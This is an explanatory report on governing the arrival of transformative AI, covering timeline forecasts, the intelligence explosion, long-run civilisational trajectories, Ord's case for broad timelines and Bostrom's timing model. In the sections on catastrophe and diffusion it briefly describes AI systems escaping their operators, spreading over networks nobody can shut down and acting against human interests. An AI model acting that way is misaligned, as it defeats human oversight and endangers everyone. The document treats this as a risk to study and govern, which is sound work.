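# Governing the arrival of transformative AI on short timelines

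## Timelines, trajectories and what governance can change

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It has not arrived, and nobody knows when it will. Governing its arrival means using rules, promises and institutions to influence how it comes about, how fast, and under whose control. People who work on this draw on forecasts of AI progress and on a smaller literature about the very long-run future of civilisation. Each has its own vocabulary, and some central terms have changed meaning in the past ten years.

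### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The phrase "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves much to judgment, he added three more detailed conditions, any one of which is enough. An AI system qualifies if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change. It also qualifies if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of the world's wages. Finally, AI technology qualifies if it drives such a change directly, as very advanced surveillance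 or autonomous weapons could.

None of these conditions requires a humanlike mind. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology enough to qualify, even if it were useless at most jobs. Readers have tended to underestimate how large a change the term implies. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and distinguished it from the milder changes people call a "fourth industrial revolution". A more recent threshold, which the philosopher Toby Ord uses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), conveys the scale better: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress.

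Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. This definition, one of many, is based on ability, whereas "transformative" is based on effect. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and speed, each worth a tenth of the total score. The scale excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how, so a system could score 100% without being able to replace a surgeon or a tax lawyer. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has set a considerably higher bar, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects these and other definitions and criticises all of them,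 chiefly because human cognition is itself not very general.

Forecasters who define AGI differently can agree about every future machine and still name different years for its arrival. Some would therefore drop the term, but Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. A hiker who sees the cloud ahead does well to plan for it, although no one can say at which step the haze becomes the cloud. The concept is most useful from a distance and least useful at the boundary, which Ord thinks is now close. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing systems already count as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but grants that the point is debatable.

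Superintelligence is the level above that, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligent system would almost certainly be transformative, but a narrow system could transform the world too, so the broader term "transformative AI" suits questions of governance.

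### Timelines and the intelligence explosion

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over when transformative AI or AGI arrives. Someone who says "2035" is usually giving the middle of a wide spread. Short timelines put much of the probability within about ten years.

"Short timelines" used to mean something longer. Karnofsky's 2016 argument for at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years was bold at the time, and three years later Muehlhauser still called the prospect of such a transition within several decades "very contentious". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the old debate in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). Before ChatGPT, the camp with short timelines held that very advanced AI might come within a lifetime, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, so preparation should start at once.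 Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within, say, 30 years and thought preparation a waste of effort. Today people with short timelines mean about five years, as Ord observes, and many who defend long ones mean 10 or 20, which once counted as short.

This shift may be limited to one community. A commenter on Toner's essay described a room of computational physicists who, when asked whether AI might soon replace them, laughed and said it would not happen in their lifetimes. One anecdote proves little, but legislators are more likely to resemble the physicists than the forecasters. The change can also mislead anyone reading older work on AI policy, where "short timelines" often left two decades to found an institution, while the newer meaning may leave one or two parliamentary terms.

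Much of the worry about very short timelines rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, uses the term for an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. The acceleration comes from a feedback loop in which AI systems that do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better systems that enlarge it further. Software matters most in the near term because a company can deploy an improved program almost immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

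Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends largely on diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries are made first. Economists measure this with *r*, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort behind it. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many researchers on the same chips. If *r* is below 1, the extra effort cannot keep up with the growing difficulty of the problems, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but concede that these rest on limited data and simplified models.

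The number also omits several possible constraints. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and it is unsettled whether those tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the little evidence available suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs of three months or more, shortages of data and tasks that resist automation could each slow the loop too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that many AI researchers reject the whole idea of an explosion. The possibility still matters for governance because a legislature that needs two years to pass a statute cannot respond in time to a change that takes six months. It would have to act beforehand, on weaker evidence.

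### Four trajectories for civilisation

Judging whether the arrival of AI went well requires some picture of what follows it. *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard classification. It defines a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the whole time it could continue to exist, and sorts the possible trajectories into four types.

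On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is into the distant future, for example as a world of cities, farms and nation-states still confined to Earth a hundred thousand years from now. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events, such as a full-scale nuclear war, do civilisation serious harm. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs set civilisation on a fundamentally different course. The clearest example is an intelligence explosion followed by a rush of new inventions. On an astronomical trajectory, civilisation expands beyond Earth, first perhaps to self-sufficient settlements elsewhere in the solar system and later to other stars.

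A single future can fit more than one type. AI might transform the economy and then either make settlement in space cheap or destroy the economy. The scheme therefore works better as a set of questions to ask about a given future than as four mutually exclusive categories.

Baum and colleagues judge the status quo unlikely to last, "especially in light of long-term astronomical processes". The physics behind that remark is not in serious doubt. The Sun brightens as it ages, and in about 5 billion years it will swell into a red giant and probably engulf the Earth, but life here will be in trouble long before then. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model to project Earth's future under two limiting assumptions. If rising temperatures speed up the weathering of rock, which draws carbon dioxide out of the air, the planet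 stays cool but plants run out of carbon dioxide, most of them by about 1.35 billion years from now and the hardiest by about 1.84 billion. If weathering responds only weakly, carbon dioxide stays in the air and heat kills the plants instead, with average temperatures above 50°C at 1.68 billion years and above 65°C at 1.87 billion. Either way, a civilisation that stays on Earth and keeps living as people do now has less than 2 billion years, unless it intervenes in the climate on a scale that would itself end the status quo.

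This is a rather weak argument about policy, because it rules out a status quo that lasts for billions of years but not one that lasts for a million. History gives a more immediate reason to doubt that the status quo will last. Karnofsky counts two epochal changes in roughly the last 10,000 years, the agricultural revolution and the industrial revolution, the second within about the last 300. Two cases are a small sample, but a way of life that has changed so thoroughly and so recently is unlikely to be permanent. If the status quo is going to end anyway, the choice is how it ends, and a policy of preserving it can succeed only for a while.

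### Collapse, extinction and lock-in

"Catastrophe" covers outcomes that differ greatly in how long their effects last. Civilisational collapse is a severe and lasting loss of population, institutions and technology, short of extinction. A pandemic that killed most people and brought down power grids, trade and government everywhere would cause a collapse, and the survivors might or might not rebuild. Extinction is the death of every human being. Chan and colleagues describe one way AI could cause it, in which systems escape their operators, spread over networks that no one can shut down, and act against human interests.

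Lock-in, a state in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time, is harder to picture because it need not kill anyone. For example, a government could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, then hand its policing, soldiering and administration to AI. Rulers have always depended on officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Chan and colleagues point out that automating key functions of the state would reduce the human consent needed to seize or consolidate power. With no one left who could refuse, such a regime might outlast any in history. Chan and colleagues also allow that the spread of AI capabilities to many actors could preserve the existing checks, so the outcome is far from certain. Lock-in is also not bad by definition, since a permanent and effective ban on slavery would count as lock-in.

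Whether a collapse is permanent matters so much because a temporary one could take up only a tiny share of the time civilisation has left. If civilisation fell and took 10,000 years to recover, about as long as the time since farming began, it would lose one part in 180,000 of the roughly 1.8 billion years in which plants can still grow on Earth, whereas extinction would lose all of them. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022), an astronomers' paper about how long technology might survive on a planet, likewise notes that catastrophe and recovery may be short compared with the Earth's remaining habitability. Ord stressed on the podcast Clearer Thinking that extinction or a permanent collapse has to happen only once and cannot be reversed. People learn to handle most dangers by making mistakes and correcting them, which is impossible when a mistake leaves nobody to correct it.

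The comparison assumes that civilisation would recover. *The Case for Technosignatures* also allows that a disaster could destroy so much infrastructure, knowledge and resources that large-scale technology never returned, which would make the collapse a permanent loss. Even a complete recovery might produce a civilisation with different values, better or worse, in which case the interruption would still have altered the trajectory.

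How much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors also depends on ethics. Someone who cares only about people now alive will think a disaster that kills everybody is only somewhat worse than one that kills nine in ten, while someone who also counts all the people who could live later will find nearly all the loss in the death of the last tenth. Baum and colleagues say that efforts to shift the long-term trajectory are especially important on some ethical frameworks, and leave the choice of framework open. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory* that criticises Bostrom, argues that those who commit genocide seek to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the earth, and that a theory of existential risk ought to recognise this. The objection has force because a people that has been wiped out does not come back when the economy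 does, so a disaster from which "civilisation" recovers can still contain permanent losses. Counting future people supports a ranking of disasters only by their effect on the total length of the future, and a recoverable collapse could still be the worst thing that has ever happened.

The umbrella term for the permanent losses is existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's future potential. The formal definition that Coefficient Giving cites instead refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the drastic and permanent destruction of its potential for desirable development. Under that definition, a future in which AI systems replaced human beings and flourished might not count as a catastrophe, because the AI systems would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. If the definition refers to "humanity",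 the same future looks like an existential catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about what governance should aim at depends on which of the two terms is used.

### What governance covers

Governments control only some of the instruments for governing AI. The quickest are voluntary commitments by AI companies, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A company can adopt such a commitment in weeks and drop it just as quickly. Voluntary disclosure also leaves gaps. Some frontier companies track how much of their own research AI now carries out, but Chan and colleagues find the coverage incomplete and uneven. National law can compel companies to do what they will not do voluntarily, but it applies only within one country's borders and can take years to pass. It may also fail to cover what matters. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not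 adequately cover a company's internal use of AI for research or do not specify what it should report. Treaties, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind several states at once. International bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, provide the staff and continuity that a treaty lacks. In general, instruments with wider reach have longer lead times, meaning the time between the proposal of a rule or institution and the day it works.

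Anyone planning for the arrival of transformative AI has to estimate how much time is left. Ord gives a wide spread of dates, and Bostrom has asked whether a later arrival would be better. Planners then have to choose what to build in that time, whether new institutions at the United Nations, an agreement among companies and states to pace the frontier, or a treaty that forbids superintelligence until it is safe. They also have to choose a goal. Ord would first bring the risk of existential catastrophe down and keep it down, a condition he calls existential security. The philosopher William MacAskill would aim for viatopia, his term for a state of society from which a near-best future remains within reach, even if we don't yet know what that future is. Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, thinks humanity should choose a worthy successor and steer towards it. These aims can place conflicting demands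 on the same institution. A body with the power to halt dangerous AI everywhere could prevent an extinction, but in the wrong hands that power could produce a lock-in.

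## How long governance has: Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

Anyone who wants to build an institution before transformative AI arrives needs to estimate how many years they have, but informed people's estimates differ by decades. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that planners should spread their belief over the whole credible range of dates, and choose work that makes sense across it, instead of trying to settle which estimate is right. He calls this holding broad timelines.

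### Why the evidence supports only a wide range

Ord starts from the disagreement among experts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Forecasters on both sides have changed their estimates in response to new evidence, so stubbornness does not explain the gap. Someone with a narrow forecast must believe that equally able people on the other side have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly, but among true equals the other side is right about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can check all their evidence.

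This argument assumes that the experts are about equally reliable, but a group with a proven record would deserve more weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A reader who took "six months" from a chief executive to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

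Todd's result is a reason to lean towards earlier dates. It does less to narrow the range, because 18 months of fast improvement does not show how much improvement AGI requires. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can have a track record on AGI before it arrives. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, under the direction of researchers who checked it. The report cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

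Ord also argues that most forecasters who publish a full probability distribution are very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known advocate of short timelines and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In early 2026, his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. None of the leading estimates in Epoch AI's collection from 2023 went from 10% to 90% probability in less than 50 years. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from about three years to about 100.

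### Why a single year misleads

Nearly all these distributions peak in the near future and have a long tail to the right. Kokotajlo's peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the event would have happened by then. His median was 2030, four years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year and another 10% chance of arrival after more than 25. Almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean something like "three to five", a much narrower range than his.

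Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance that AI would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. It would lack an emergency plan if AI came sooner, or a long-term programme if it came later.

Forecasting a single year also causes trouble in public debate. Forecasters may mean a median, but Ord suspects that most people hear a deadline and may complain if it passes and nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. Some claims about timelines also conflict less than they seem to. If one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says that 10 to 20 years is more likely, both are correct on Ord's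 distribution.

Ord would rather tell a policymaker "we don't know", although he concedes that this understates the information in the forecasts. A minister may also respond badly to it, either by treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is convenient or by waiting for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until transformative AI is imminent. Ord compares the situation to that of a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. Earthworks to divert the lava would take too long to help with an early eruption, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start the earthworks, because it may have time to finish them.

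His view changed little over the following months. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview recorded in July, he put his median for transformative AI at 2038. He thought it unlikely that it would arrive within nine months or that a company had already built it in secret, but he could not rule out either. He keeps so much probability on later dates mainly because AI systems keep passing the supposedly final test and then turn out to lack another ability. Nobody knows whether one such missing ability remains or ten. He also expects growth in computing power to slow once companies can no longer increase it by redirecting existing chip production towards AI.

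### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Published dates differ partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's November revision, considers a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with one would rather employ no human researchers than employ the best in the world without AI. All the group's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

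Company leaders tend to give dates for AGI without specifying a test for whether it has arrived. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis estimated five to ten years in December 2025 and two to three years in October 2026. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, so his dates are partly advocacy. Investors also give dates without a test. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), discusses a prediction that the investor Nathan Benaich made in October. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and of the previous ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he did not define AGI this time, so it is unclear what would count as success.

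Lee contrasts this with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which wrote down its definition first. The panel's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, according to the institute's June 2026 post, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
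| Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, cited by Ord for Forethought | Early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, cited by Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
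| Ord, interviewed by 80,000 Hours | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world and has doubled the speed of science | 2038 |
| AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, cited by Lee | April–May 2026 | AI beats professionals in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 |
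| AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Several of these dates are compatible. A company could automate its own research in 2027 and still need years to reach the level Ord has in mind. Metaculus has to choose criteria that someone can check, which tend to be easier to meet and so produce earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in ordinary products and when it visibly affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

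The wording of a question also has a surprisingly large effect on forecasts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median for machines that outperform humans at every task. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but it is hard to believe that adoption alone would take 69 years. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast and formed one partly in response to the wording.

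Different definitions of AGI explain only some of the disagreement, though. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra answered the same question, about when AI could replace 99% of the remote jobs that then existed. Their medians were far apart, although their distributions overlapped considerably. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Agreeing on a definition of AGI would remove some of the differences in the table, but forecasters would still disagree about how fast AI will improve.

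### The trends behind the short estimates

The case for early dates rests largely on measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete alone and the share of AI research it now does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates each task by the time a human professional would need for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, often completing tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours.

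By simple extrapolation, a horizon of 16 hours in mid-2026 would reach about 2,000 hours, a full working year, after seven more doublings. That would happen in late 2028 at four months per doubling, or in the second half of 2030 at the old rate of seven months.

It is less clear what such a horizon would mean. METR's tasks are clearly specified jobs in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, where a program can check the answer, so companies can train models very effectively. The human professionals start each task without knowing the code, and Wiblin thinks someone who worked on it every day might in some cases need only a tenth of the time. Employers also need a success rate well above 50%. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at its 50% horizon always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the middle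 third, but somebody still has to do the tasks the model never completes.

The forecasters who relied most on this measure have become wary of it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trend implies. The time horizon inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

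The figures on AI's share of AI research come mostly from Anthropic. In 2026 the company reported that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged, and that each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude's success rate on harder, open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months. But code is only one part of research, and more of it brings diminishing returns. Anthropic also examined research judgment, using cases selected because the researchers thought they had gone wrong. Claude proposed a better direction than the human researcher in 64% of these cases, but in only 20% of cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well. AI models judged which direction was better.

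METR then estimated that overall progress at Anthropic was about twice the company's historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This estimate prompted the November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given only an even chance of one before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within six to 12 months.

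Naam's evidence and METR's can be reconciled, because researchers could work much faster with systems that do thousands of short tasks well, even if those systems still fail at month-long projects. But it matters which measure predicts future progress. If long, messy projects are the bottleneck, the current acceleration could level off once AI has taken over the short tasks.

The date of transformative AI would remain uncertain even if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027. Wiblin thinks a fully automated company might progress 10 or 20 times faster, or only twice as fast, because computing power could remain a bottleneck. Lifland and colleagues also published their November forecast quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions. Their work is a good reason to put more probability on the next two years, but their forecast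 moved too far in three months to give much support for a narrow distribution.

### Diffusion and the slow view

Some sceptics of short timelines accept that AI is improving quickly but doubt that society will change as fast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and conclude that policy should build resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Sarma and colleagues cite the essay alongside research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first factories adopted electric power.

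Experiments with AI in ordinary business give this view some support. Andon Labs put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the café's AI manager had arranged electricity and broadband and was supervising two baristas. It had also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, although the café could not cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés lose money, so the experiment is weak evidence that a person would have done better. AI models have also improved since, but one that does well on coding benchmarks may still handle a supplier's deadline badly.

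Ord suggests that the delay might persist even with far more intelligent systems, because they could still lack experience. He told 80,000 Hours that a new superintelligence might resemble a brilliant graduate, the best applicant for any entry-level job but without the experience to run Apple. Some of that experience comes only with time, because no number of copies can learn from a business cycle that has not happened yet. He guesses that this could add six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

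Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor usually reply that electricity is a poor model for software. A factory had to replace its machinery to make full use of electric power, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Neither point is decisive. The first overlooks that trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one, and the second assumes the kind of capability that is in dispute.

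A better objection is that some dangers don't depend on diffusion. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat from the day it exists, whether or not anybody sells it. An intelligence explosion would likewise require thorough adoption by only a few AI companies, which are the most eager users of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a capability shown in a laboratory does not necessarily lead to a successful attack, because attackers still face practical barriers and defenders have AI too. That is a fair point about misuse by outsiders, but it is less reassuring about a system that escapes its developers. The slow view is therefore most convincing about employment and productivity, where governments will probably see much of the change coming, and least convincing about hazards that could arise inside a laboratory.

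### Early arrival, late arrival and slow work

A wide distribution of arrival dates leaves open how people should divide their effort. One influential argument favours focusing on worlds in which AI arrives early, even if they are less likely. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each person's contribution will matter more, and society will be least prepared. Ord accepts the argument but thinks the extra value of a slower project sometimes outweighs the chance that it will finish too late.

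By contrast, some work yields little for years and a great deal afterwards. In 2009 Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have a real effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

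Work that prepares for early arrival can take priority even if early arrival is only a quarter as likely as late arrival. Ord's 20% for arrival within five years leaves 80% for later arrival. Suppose that 1,000 people will have worked on the problem if AI comes early and 10,000 if it comes late, and that the effect of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already at work. A unit of work then has ten times the effect if AI comes early, say 10 against 1. If priority is probability multiplied by effect, early arrival has a priority of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and late arrival has a priority of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

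Now suppose the same unit of work goes into a slow project, such as founding a research field, that has no effect within five years but an effect of 10 after that. The expected effect in the late world is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, which reverses the answer. Including quick work's remaining effect of 1 in the late world raises the total for quick work to 2.8, which narrows the gap only slightly.

Quick work becomes the better choice again if early arrival is likely enough. At a probability of 50%, quick work is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and the slow project 0.5 × 10 = 5. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the slow project is worth more only when its effect in the late world exceeds 1 + 10*p*/(1 − *p*). That threshold is 3.5 when *p* is 20%, 11 at 50% and 41 at 80%. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to early arrival, and that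 an advantage of 10 or 100 times would easily make up for this. In the example, an advantage of 10 is more than enough at his own probabilities but slightly too small at 50%. Someone who takes the November forecasts to mean that transformative AI will probably come by 2030 should be much more selective about slow projects than Ord is.

The tenfold advantage of early worlds is the least secure number in the example. Fewer people will be working on the problem in those worlds, but the problem may also be harder to solve in the time available. Mowshowitz says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If a unit of work has an effect of only 2 in the early world, and that world has a probability of 50%, quick work is worth 1.5 and the slow project is worth far more. The argument from neglect therefore depends on identifying a particular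 piece of work that could succeed at short notice.

Ord guesses that an individual whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for AI timelines. He also warns against choosing a plan to avoid feeling foolish later, because a project that AI overtakes may still have been the right bet. People who expect transformative AI to arrive late should tie their work less closely to today's companies and politicians. By 2035 different firms may lead the field and different parties may hold power, so a compromise made to please current leaders may have achieved nothing.

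Ord recommends that people in the community specialise. They don't each have to hedge against every date, as long as somebody is working on each plausible one. This makes sense because another person doing quick work adds less value as more people do it. Ord thinks governments pay far too little attention to early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily. He is unsure about the second claim because nobody has a full picture of what those people are all doing.

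### Policies that depend on the date and policies that do not

Governments face a similar choice, and Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much each depends on a forecast. They call a policy robust if it is worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods nobody has yet invented. Their examples are technical expertise within government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capability trends, and forums for international coordination. They call a policy timeline-contingent if it makes sense only under particular assumptions about the date. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense if timelines are short, while waiting to see how AI affects employment makes sense if they are longer.

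The distinction helps in assessing a common argument that governments should assume the earliest date, because preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. This argument works well for robust policies, since a government that trained evaluators too early would still have the evaluators. It is too broad for contingent policies, because it would justify almost any precaution against a large enough catastrophe. Badly timed rules also do harm. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance burdens that favour large companies over start-ups, and research that people abandon before anyone can measure the loss.

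Contingent policies can wait for evidence, but the right evidence depends on the subject. Sarma and colleagues would tie security measures to what a model can do before its release, and would base them on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can follow observed changes in wages and employment, but work on the systems for delivering it has to start earlier, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate and set up.

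One way to manage this is to agree in advance on a trigger, such as AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans but warn against making the response automatic. Reassessing first helps a government avoid an automatic response that turns out to be wrong, but the government could also reassess and do nothing. Policy barely changed when AI passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable.

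Sarma and colleagues admit that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready on the shortest credible timelines. An evaluation institute that takes three years to staff is worth building whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but it would be useless if the decisive events come in 2027. Planners therefore need to know how long each robust policy takes to work, and to start with the parts that would be of some use next year.

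## Whether to hurry or wait: Bostrom's model of optimal timing

Much writing on AI risk assumes that transformative AI should come later rather than sooner, because researchers would have more time to make it safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines that assumption from the standpoint of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, everyone who died while the world waited for a safer version would lose the chance of a very long life.

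Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas some earlier writers compared it to Russian roulette, which nobody has to play. The patient may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill him within months if he refuses surgery. Whether and when to operate depends on how risky the operation is, how fast surgeons are improving and how long the patient can hold out.

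Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of existing people. It leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. In a note to the online edition, Bostrom says he may never do that work and advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The numbers are still the easiest way to see which assumptions matter.

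### The go/no-go rule

The simplest version of the model offers two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Let *L*₀ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, *L*₁ the number they would have if it went well, and *p* the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Never launching gives *L*₀ years. Launching gives *L*₁ years with probability 1 − *p* and none otherwise, so it gives (1 − *p*)*L*₁ years on average. Launching is better if (1 − *p*)*L*₁ > *L*₀, which is the same as

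*p* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

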